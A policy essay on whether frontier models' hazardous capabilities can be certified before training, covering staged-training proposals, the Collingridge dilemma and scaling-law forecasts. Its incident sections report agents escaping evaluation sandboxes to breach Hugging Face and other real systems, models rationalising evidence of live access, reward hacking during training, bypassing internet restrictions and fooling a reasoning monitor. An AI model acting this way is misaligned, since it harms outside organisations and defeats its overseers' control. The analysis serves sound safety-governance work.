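# Whether an AI model's dangerous capabilities can be evaluated before the model is trained

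## Is it a contradiction to require a safety test before training?

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would forbid a company to train a new frontier model until the company or a regulator has shown that the model will lack hazardous capabilities. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Hazardous capabilities are those that could cause or enable mass harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. Developers and researchers ordinarily look for these capabilities by testing a model, so requiring a test before training seems contradictory. Whether it is depends on how these models are developed and what the rule accepts as evidence of safety.

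### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically. The network processes examples, and an algorithm measures how far the outputs are from their targets, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, the network learns patterns that no programmer specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software, which follows hand-written instructions.

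Pretraining comes first and usually takes up most of the computation. The developer trains the network on a large and varied body of text, images or other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines this model by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). The developer typically alternates this work with tests until the model meets the specification. A training run is the whole process, from the first pretraining step to the last post-training step. During the run, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which they can test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from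 post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Tests on a base model can therefore miss much of what the finished model will do.

Before training, a developer knows the model's design, its data and the number of arithmetic operations the run will use (its training compute), but these do not amount to a list of the model's abilities. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next word or part of a word, and skills such as translation and programming arise as it gets better at this. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers could unintentionally produce models with skills in deception, cyber-attack or weapons design in this way. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They observe that a model's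 overall error tends to fall smoothly as compute, data and size increase, a pattern that researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws. Particular abilities have nevertheless improved quite suddenly, and their examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute this reading of the evidence.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers work out how a model could contribute to some kind of harm, devise safe tasks that require the same skill, and try to get the model to perform them. For a biological risk, the task might be to find the faults in a laboratory protocol for a harmless organism. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do through prompts, tools and extra training. Ideally, the developer has decided beforehand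 how to respond to a given result, such as by holding back the release or halting further training.

A capability forecast predicts what a model will be able to do, using only evidence from other models because the model itself can't be tested yet. Even a forecast that turns out to be exactly right is therefore not a test of that model.

Proposals also use "before" to refer to different moments. "Before training" means before any stage of the run has begun, when the only evidence is plans, forecasts and results from earlier models. ("Pretraining" is the name of a training stage, but the "pre-training risk assessments" that Anderljung and colleagues describe take place before the run.) "Before internal deployment" means before the company's own staff use the model for work, such as writing the company's software. Testers can examine the model itself by then, but somebody could already steal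 its weights from the servers that store them. "Before release" means before people outside the company can use the model, though staff may have been using it for months. Anderljung and colleagues point out that these boundaries are blurry in practice, because companies often give a new model to paid testers and their own employees well before any wide release.

### How three reasonable claims add up to a ban

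In its strictest form, the requirement rests on three claims:

1. Nobody may begin to train a model without a certificate that the model lacks hazardous capabilities.
2. A certificate for a model requires results from tests on that very model.
3. Tests on a model yield results only once the model has gone through training.

Each of the three positions is reasonable on its own. Requiring a certificate before training is the precaution itself. Insisting on the model's own results is a natural response to abilities that appear without warning, since evidence about another model can't rule them out. The claim that a test needs a trained model is little more than a definition of a test.

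Suppose a company trains a model and obeys the rule. It must get its certificate before training starts. But the certifier can't sign without the test results, and the results can't arrive before there is a trained model to test. Because training takes time, that model exists only after training starts. The certificate would therefore have to come both before and after the start of training, which is impossible, so no company can lawfully train a model.

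The three claims are consistent, since all of them can be true if nobody trains a model. A contradiction arises only if we add that a company may sometimes go ahead with training. A rule worded as a licensing requirement ("not until") therefore has the effect of a ban ("never"). Critics made a similar charge against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

A rule that requires a safety test before training bans models that would have passed every test along with those that would have failed, because neither can be tested until it is trained. Better evaluations, more money or more scrupulous developers would not make it possible to comply. Legislators can exempt smaller training runs by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the duty applies, but the rule would still ban every model above it.

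In the rule, "that very model" has to mean the model with its finished weights. Otherwise, a tester could satisfy the rule by running every evaluation on the network before the first training step, when its weights are random. The network would produce gibberish and show no hazardous capabilities. The certificate would be accurate but worthless, because training will replace those weights.

"Model" could also mean the recipe, which is everything the developer decides on: the network design, the data, the training compute, the algorithms and the plan for post-training. Two runs of one recipe from different random starting points produce different sets of weights, usually with broadly similar abilities, though they aren't guaranteed to match in every respect. If a certificate may cover a recipe, tests on one set of weights can support permission to produce another. That makes the rule less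 absolute, but it helps only with repeat runs, because the first run of a recipe has no certificate. If a law certifying recipes took effect today, companies could remake existing models but couldn't train a more capable one, which is the case the proposals are about.

### Which claim to give up

Anyone who wants the rule to permit some training has to drop one of the three claims. The hardest to drop is the claim that testing a model requires having the model. Without it, a developer could only calculate the results from the design and the data, and that would be a forecast, not a test. The realistic options are therefore to drop one of the other two claims.

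A regulator can accept other evidence in place of the model's own test results. Shevlane and colleagues describe how this might work. Before a frontier training run, the developer evaluates its previous models and small experimental versions leading up to the new one, then tries to forecast how the planned model will score. The findings go into a "training risk assessment". If they are worrying, the developer can study the cause, change the training method, or train a smaller model than planned. In a mature system, an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve the decision to proceed. All this evidence is available before training, but the forecast can miss abilities that appear suddenly with scale or come from a new post-training method, because they may not show up in the earlier results.

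The substitute can also be a plan. The clearest example is *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that a regulator verify the developer's estimates, safety measures and security before issuing a "Training Authorization". The authorization would fix the details of the model, the timetable, the compute and the data centres, and final certification would come later. An inspector can check most of these items in advance because the developer controls them, but they describe the training run, and only the estimates bear on what the model will be able to do.

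A certifier can go further and assess only containment, asking whether the model, whatever its abilities, could cause harm from inside the facility where the company trains and tests it. Engineers can examine locks, networks and procedures before a training run, but they must judge these barriers without knowing how good the model will be at getting past them.

Each substitution changes what the certificate means. Instead of "this model lacks hazardous capabilities", it means "models like this one have lacked them so far", "we expect this one to lack them", or "it could not act on them here". Any of these may be enough reason to allow a training run. A legislator who accepts one of them should say so in the statute, because keeping the original wording encourages developers to certify what they do not know.

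Alternatively, a regulator can keep requiring test results but let training start without them, by separating permission to begin from permission to continue. The company trains up to an agreed point, testers examine the checkpoint, and the result determines whether training continues. Shevlane and colleagues recommend evaluations at regular intervals during a run, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators might require them, so that a dangerous ability that appears partway does not grow or spread unnoticed. Each decision to continue then rests on tests of an existing model. But there is no checkpoint to test before the first stretch of training, so the regulator has to allow it on other grounds, most plausibly that the model will still be weaker than models already known to be harmless. And even if testers don't find a dangerous ability at a checkpoint, later training, including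 post-training, may add it.

A regulator can also allow training to finish and require the test afterwards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk (cyber-attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the others), and the government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. This avoids requiring a test of a model that doesn't exist yet, but it means a hazardous model may exist while the tests are carried out.

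Finally, one can accept all three claims and still defend the ban. Some people want frontier training to stop, so the argument about the order of testing and training does not count against their position. They still have to explain how the ban could ever end, since the condition written into it cannot be met.

None of these positions is unusual. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94 per cent agreed that the leading laboratories should conduct risk assessments before training, and 98 per cent agreed that they should do so before deployment. The sample is small, and it is much easier to agree that a company should assess a risk than that it must not start training until it passes the assessment. But the figures suggest that the experts saw nothing absurd in assessing a model's risks before it exists, as long as the assessment doesn't require testing the model.

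### What is impossible and what is only hard

No one can observe a model's finished weights before the training run that produces them, so no one can certify the results of such an observation. This is a logical limit that research cannot remove. Every other difficulty is a matter of degree: how accurately researchers can forecast a model's scores, how closely a weaker model resembles the planned one, and how well engineers can build containment. If a law requires accurate forecasts, tests on a similar weaker model, or secure containment, developers may be unable to meet the required standard today but may be able to later.

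Proving that a model lacks a capability is a separate matter, and confusing the two has done some harm to the debate. Such proof is impossible before training and nearly impossible afterwards. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that exhaustive testing is, according to Anderljung and colleagues, nearly impossible. Some abilities are also discovered late. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step could improve its answers, and a model with access to a calculator or a search engine can do things it could not do without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected, and that results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict real-world risk.

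A statute that requires certainty will fail whether it schedules the test before training, before release or at any other time. If it requires adequate evidence instead, testing before release has an advantage over forecasting before training, though a smaller one than it first appears. A test that finds a hazardous capability settles the matter, which no forecast can do. A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because testers have to infer from the tasks they tried to the tasks they did not. A forecast that the capability will be absent also relies on an inference, from other models to this one. A clean test is still much better evidence than a favourable forecast because it examines the model in question, but the difference is one of degree.

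The wording of the finding matters here almost as much as its date. "The testers did not find the capability" is a claim that someone can check. "The model does not have the capability" goes beyond what any set of tests can show. "The model could not acquire the capability" is even stronger, because it covers fine-tuning and tools that do not exist yet. A rule that requires this last finding before training combines two difficulties, proving the strongest claim and doing so before the model exists, and critics can easily mistake the combination for a single impossibility.

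### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In his account, a society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if people know that the technology has or will have those effects and are able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its consequences to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent", he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

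*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but the car is hard to change because roads, towns and industries have grown up around it. Collingridge called the early difficulty the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the late one the "control horn".

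People who write about AI often invoke the dilemma, which applies most directly to writing rules. Amodei, for example, argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed legislation would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed.

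The question of testing a model before training is narrower than the one Collingridge raised, and in some respects easier. Collingridge was concerned with a technology's social consequences. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that these become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into economic life. Whether a model can design a pathogen is primarily a fact about the model, so testers can begin to investigate it as soon as there are weights to run. A newly trained model is also easier to control than an established technology, because society has not yet been organized around it and the company can restrict or delete it while it is on the company's own servers. After training and before release, people can therefore learn about a model while they can still do something about it, an opportunity they did not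 have with Collingridge's example of the motor car.

Developers are under pressure during this interval. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the developer may have promised it to customers and investors. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw this and advised developers not to assume that a training run will finish on schedule, to have other work ready for chips that would otherwise sit idle, and to avoid firm promises about release dates. This is a small-scale version of the entrenchment Collingridge described, and it begins before the public has heard of the model.

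Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, which includes a remedy that also applies here. Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless, and he recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. Training in stages, with a test at each checkpoint and the power to stop, is such a decision. So is keeping a new model contained until testers have finished with it.

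Croy raises an objection that also applies to training runs. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. Someone who has given up on prediction has no reason to prefer the correctable path. In a training run, the right strength of containment and the right distance between checkpoints depend on what the model might become able to do, so even a regulator who declines to certify a forecast needs one to set the conditions. Croy answers that predictability is a matter of degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the motor car in 1908, because so much about cars was already known. Similarly, a new frontier model's capabilities should be easier to foresee if its recipe differs little from the last one than if it relies on a new method of training.

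Unlike a car prototype, which can't pollute cities if it never leaves the factory, an AI model can do damage before its release if somebody steals the weights or if the company's own use of it goes wrong. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that most of the reasons to expect a catastrophe from AI apply whether a system gains influence outside its intended domain before or after deployment. If this is right, a model can already be dangerous between training and release, and a test just before release may come too late.

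## Why not train the model first and test it before release?

The simplest way to make the rule workable is Amodei's proposal to let the company finish training and require the test before release. This works against harms that require people outside the company to use the model, but several other harms can occur earlier.

### Harms that a test before release can prevent

People who want a model's help to write malicious software or make a weapon normally have to reach it through the company's website or its API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. They cannot use the model before the company releases it, however capable it is. If a test before release finds a hazardous capability, the company can still withhold the model, offer it only to vetted customers, or add filters that block dangerous requests. If the test misses something, the company can cut off access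 later, unless it has published the weights for anyone to download.

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Because Astra had not been released, the public could not use it while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI was already training and testing the model, and it had to delay much of that work until it could move the work to more secure facilities.

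A test before release can also miss things. The think tank Centre for Future Generations notes in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, and that researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as $200. These are good reasons to distrust a test that finds no danger, but a forecast made before training is even weaker evidence. The think tank's more relevant argument is that somebody may steal or leak a new model even if the company finds that it is dangerous and decides not to release it.

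### METR's case for acting earlier

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities, argued in January 2025 against relying on pre-release tests. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three kinds of harm that can occur before release.

The first risk is that someone steals the weights, which would let them run the model without the developer's filters. METR points out that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can end the risk from using a model by closing its API or stopping internal use, but if it only stops training, it still has weights that somebody could steal.

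Good security takes time to build. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by early April the company considered its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning. Most teams met their targets by early summer. Anthropic had been training a version of the model since at least February, so the weights existed before this effort began. An accurate forecast could have let the company start earlier, even if it was too uncertain to certify anything.

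METR's second concern is that employees might misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons, before anyone has tested it. Safeguards designed for the public may not cover people with special access. Anthropic uses filters, first deployed in May 2025, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Their absence would have made misuse easier, though it is not evidence that a contractor misused a model.

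Third, a model might pursue goals that nobody intended. METR was thinking of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long series of actions. Inside the company, such agents could sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. METR noted that this could happen even during training.

METR recommended that companies test earlier and forecast better, avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle, and at the very least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It said they should secure the weights of existing models before building more powerful ones, and monitor how staff and agents use them. It also wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, publish their policies for deciding when to scale up, and protect whistleblowers better. METR did not ask for a certificate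 before training, and it conceded that tests before release prevent many harms and are probably necessary.

The best reply to METR is that its argument justifies earlier tests and better security, but not a demand for evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet. A company could test checkpoints during training, keep its staff from using the model until the tests are complete, and guard the weights throughout. The deadline for testing would move from before release to before anyone uses the model, which is still after training has begun.

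This reply is convincing for misuse by insiders and for internal deployment, because the company decides when its staff get access. It is less convincing for theft, because the company needs a forecast of the model's abilities to decide how much security to buy. It is least convincing for a model that acts outside its limits during training or testing, because the harm then comes from the same work that is supposed to produce the evidence. METR could present this only as a possibility in January 2025, but it happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

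### Incidents during evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents escaped their isolated computers, reached the internet and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. They obtained some private data and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

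Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model. The test also made an escape more dangerous, because OpenAI left off safeguards that it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Anyone who tests for hazardous capabilities faces this problem, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Some supporters of a ban argue that nobody could safely test a sufficiently capable system.

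OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. An outside partner had built the test environments. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real.

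The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that it had gone undetected for roughly three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so testing even an unfinished model can do harm if the testers fail to contain it.

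Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. Its pre-release checks had not shown that the problem was this severe. When researchers recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but the results suggest that developers need to test what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

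### Incidents during training

The trouble at OpenAI began in May and June, before the July tests, while the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning. Some agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. One team noticed signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. When OpenAI later examined one of the training runs, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI could therefore have learned about the danger from the partly trained model, weeks before the evaluation when the break-in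 took place.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, it was also holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Anthropic briefly stopped its internal cybersecurity tests, suspended those run by outside partners, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

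In a later incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, an agent got round the restrictions on its internet access during a training task that involved searching for information, and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did produce an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned that model's training, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with software tools.

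The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

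These pauses show that a leading developer can stop a frontier run and restart it within weeks, which makes it more plausible that a regulator could grant permission to train in stages. But the companies chose when to stop and when they had done enough to resume, and they stopped only after something had gone wrong. Anthropic did better in February, when a check during a run caught a fault while it was still easy to correct. A version of Mythos was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training.

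### Effects of internal use

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model for long tasks, which its own staff had been using, had taken unwanted actions. OpenAI put the model back into use with a new monitoring system. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of these actions than had been caught before. OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity, including one in which the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources. A test before release would not have protected the company while its staff were using the model.

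Using a model internally can also have effects even if the model does not misbehave. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff were using unreleased Anthropic models, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. The public cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

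Automated AI research is one of the four risks for which Amodei wants a test before release, but for this risk such a test may come late or never take place. A company can use a model for this research as soon as its own staff have access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic has no plans to release at least one of them.

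### Would an assessment before training have helped?

A forecast of the models' hacking ability would probably not have prevented the incidents. The companies already suspected that their models were good at hacking, which is why they were running the tests. They misjudged whether the models would stay within their limits and whether the barriers would stop the models if they didn't.

An inspection of the safeguards would have been more useful. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not applied them to the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. An inspector could have found that gap without knowing anything about the model's abilities. An inspector could also have found, before Anthropic's tests, that the internet connection was open.

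The main evidence for these claims comes from the companies, which have an interest in showing that better procedures would have been enough. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the OpenAI incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Monitoring also appears to have limits. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's surroundings as not real. The September incident occurred after OpenAI had strengthened its controls and set out its assumptions about them.

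The incidents are therefore a strong reason to assess containment, monitoring and emergency procedures before training starts, and to check them again as the model improves. They do not show that a company must prove its model harmless before training it. The damage was real but far short of mass harm, and in most cases the companies could have prevented it with measures that did not require forecasting the model's capabilities. Such measures might not be enough for a much more capable model, and a single containment failure could then be far more serious.

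### The latest useful test for each risk

The training incidents at OpenAI took place while agents were using software tools. During pretraining, a network only makes predictions and cannot act on them. A company can therefore test a checkpoint after pretraining, before giving the model tools, though later training may add abilities that the test could not find. The weights can be worth stealing before then, so they have to be protected during pretraining. The table gives the latest stage at which testing the model could still prevent each kind of harm, if the test finds the problem and the company acts on it.

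| Type of risk | Latest stage at which a test could prevent the harm | What a test at that stage cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by members of the public | Before release | Monitoring after release, for abilities that the test missed |
| Misuse by employees or contractors | Before they get access | Limits on access, and filters that also apply to insiders |
| Harm from the company's own use, including faster AI research | Before internal deployment | Monitoring of the model's work inside the company |
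| Theft of the weights | During training, at a checkpoint that is not yet dangerous | Security that is in place before the weights become dangerous |
| A model acting outside its limits during an evaluation | Before that evaluation, in a safer test of the same model or an earlier checkpoint | Containment that does not rely on the model's good behaviour |
| A model acting outside its limits during training | Before the company gives it tools, and again at checkpoints as training continues | Containment, and a reliable way to stop the run |

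## How far can a model's capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

To plan security and containment before training a model, a company needs a forecast of the model's capabilities. Researchers usually forecast in two steps. They predict the model's loss, a measure of its overall error, from the size of the planned training run, and then use the loss to predict how well it will do on particular tasks. Forecasts of loss have often been accurate, but forecasts of task scores have been much less reliable. Dangerous capabilities are abilities to do particular tasks, so predicting them depends on the less reliable step.

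### From training compute to loss

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 per cent.

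Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a scaling law to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, another name for the weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
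- A and α determine how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how quickly this shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of training.

The developer chooses N and D, so anyone who has the five constants can calculate the loss of a planned run before it begins. The training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, would have done better for the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. To test this, they trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

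Estimating the constants has proved harder. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. Their own estimates are 1.82 for E, 482 for A, 2,085 for B, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, these constants give a loss of 1.97, and the unrounded originals give 1.92. For a run with a hundred times the compute (ten times the parameters and ten times the text), the predictions are 1.89 and 1.81. The gap between them grows from about 0.05 to 0.08, which is nearly as large as the improvement a forecaster would be trying to predict, since the extra compute lowers the loss by less than 0.09 on the newer constants.

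Much of that gap comes from an avoidable mistake, but better fitting does not remove the underlying problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the corrected method on the same data. The formula fit all the runs well, but when it was fitted only to smaller runs, it predicted larger runs less accurately as the difference in compute increased.

A developer can make better predictions by holding its methods constant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a training system built to behave predictably at different scales. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a simpler formula, with compute as the only variable, and measured the loss on its own code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began but used no results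 from the run, so it could have made the same forecast before training. It reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

### From loss to a score on a task

To predict whether a model with an expected loss of 1.89 will be able to break into a computer network, a forecaster needs to know how scores on relevant tasks change as loss falls. Weak models score near zero (or near chance on a multiple-choice test), strong models score near 100 per cent, and scores often climb steeply in between. Researchers therefore often use an S-shaped curve to relate scores to loss.

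An example with invented numbers shows what this does to errors. Suppose that the share of hacking tasks a model completes follows the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(100 × (L − 1.90)))

Equal steps in loss then have very unequal effects.

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.99 | 0.01% |
| 1.96 | 0.2% |
| 1.93 | 5% |
| 1.90 | 50% |
| 1.87 | 95% |

A hypothetical regulator allows training to start only if the forecast score is below 20 per cent. The developer predicts a loss of 1.93, which corresponds to a score of 5 per cent, and the regulator approves. When training ends, the loss is 1.90. The loss forecast was wrong by less than 2 per cent, but the model completes half the tasks, ten times as many as expected. An error of that size is quite plausible, because the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report for the constant E alone is 0.03. The same error would be harmless at the bottom of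 the curve, where a developer who predicted a loss of 1.99 and got 1.96 would have correctly expected almost no successes.

The example also makes forecasting too easy by assuming that the curve is known. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it from smaller models. If those models all have losses of 1.96 or higher, they fail nearly every time, and a curve that climbs around 1.90 fits their results about as well as one that climbs around 1.80. On a test of 100 tasks, the best of them would most likely complete none, whichever curve was correct.

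Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its pass rates on most of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using only information from before the run and a finding that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate from small models, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group whose results it published in detail and nearly as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. A dangerous capability that no existing model has would be hard to predict for the same reason as the excluded problems.

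People outside OpenAI had less information to base their predictions on. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions* describes a forecast, based on an estimate of the model's loss, that GPT-4 would score 79.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, making about a third fewer mistakes than predicted.

### The dispute over abrupt gains

Capabilities would be hardest to predict if they appeared suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On an arithmetic test, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.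 Scores for LaMDA, another family of models, rose sharply at about 10²³ operations.

Explaining a model's failures too confidently can lead to wrong predictions about later models. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to judge how a word is used in different sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the standard version, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training method might be to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later succeeded without the major design changes they had proposed. In 2020, a safety assessor could have cited GPT-3's result and its developers' plausible technical explanation as reasons to expect bigger models of the same kind to fail too.

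In 2023 *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied that abrupt gains can result from how researchers score answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right only about 3 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent accuracy per digit, this rises to 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent, to 59 per cent. Steady improvement can therefore look abrupt when researchers count only complete answers. Testing too few questions can have a similar effect, because a small test can miss rare early successes.

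Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete. On six of their tasks, loss improved among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But abrupt gains also occurred on classification tasks, where a model gives a single answer rather than a string of digits that must all be right. They also could not use the smooth improvement in loss to predict where the score would start to rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by more gradual measures, including the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

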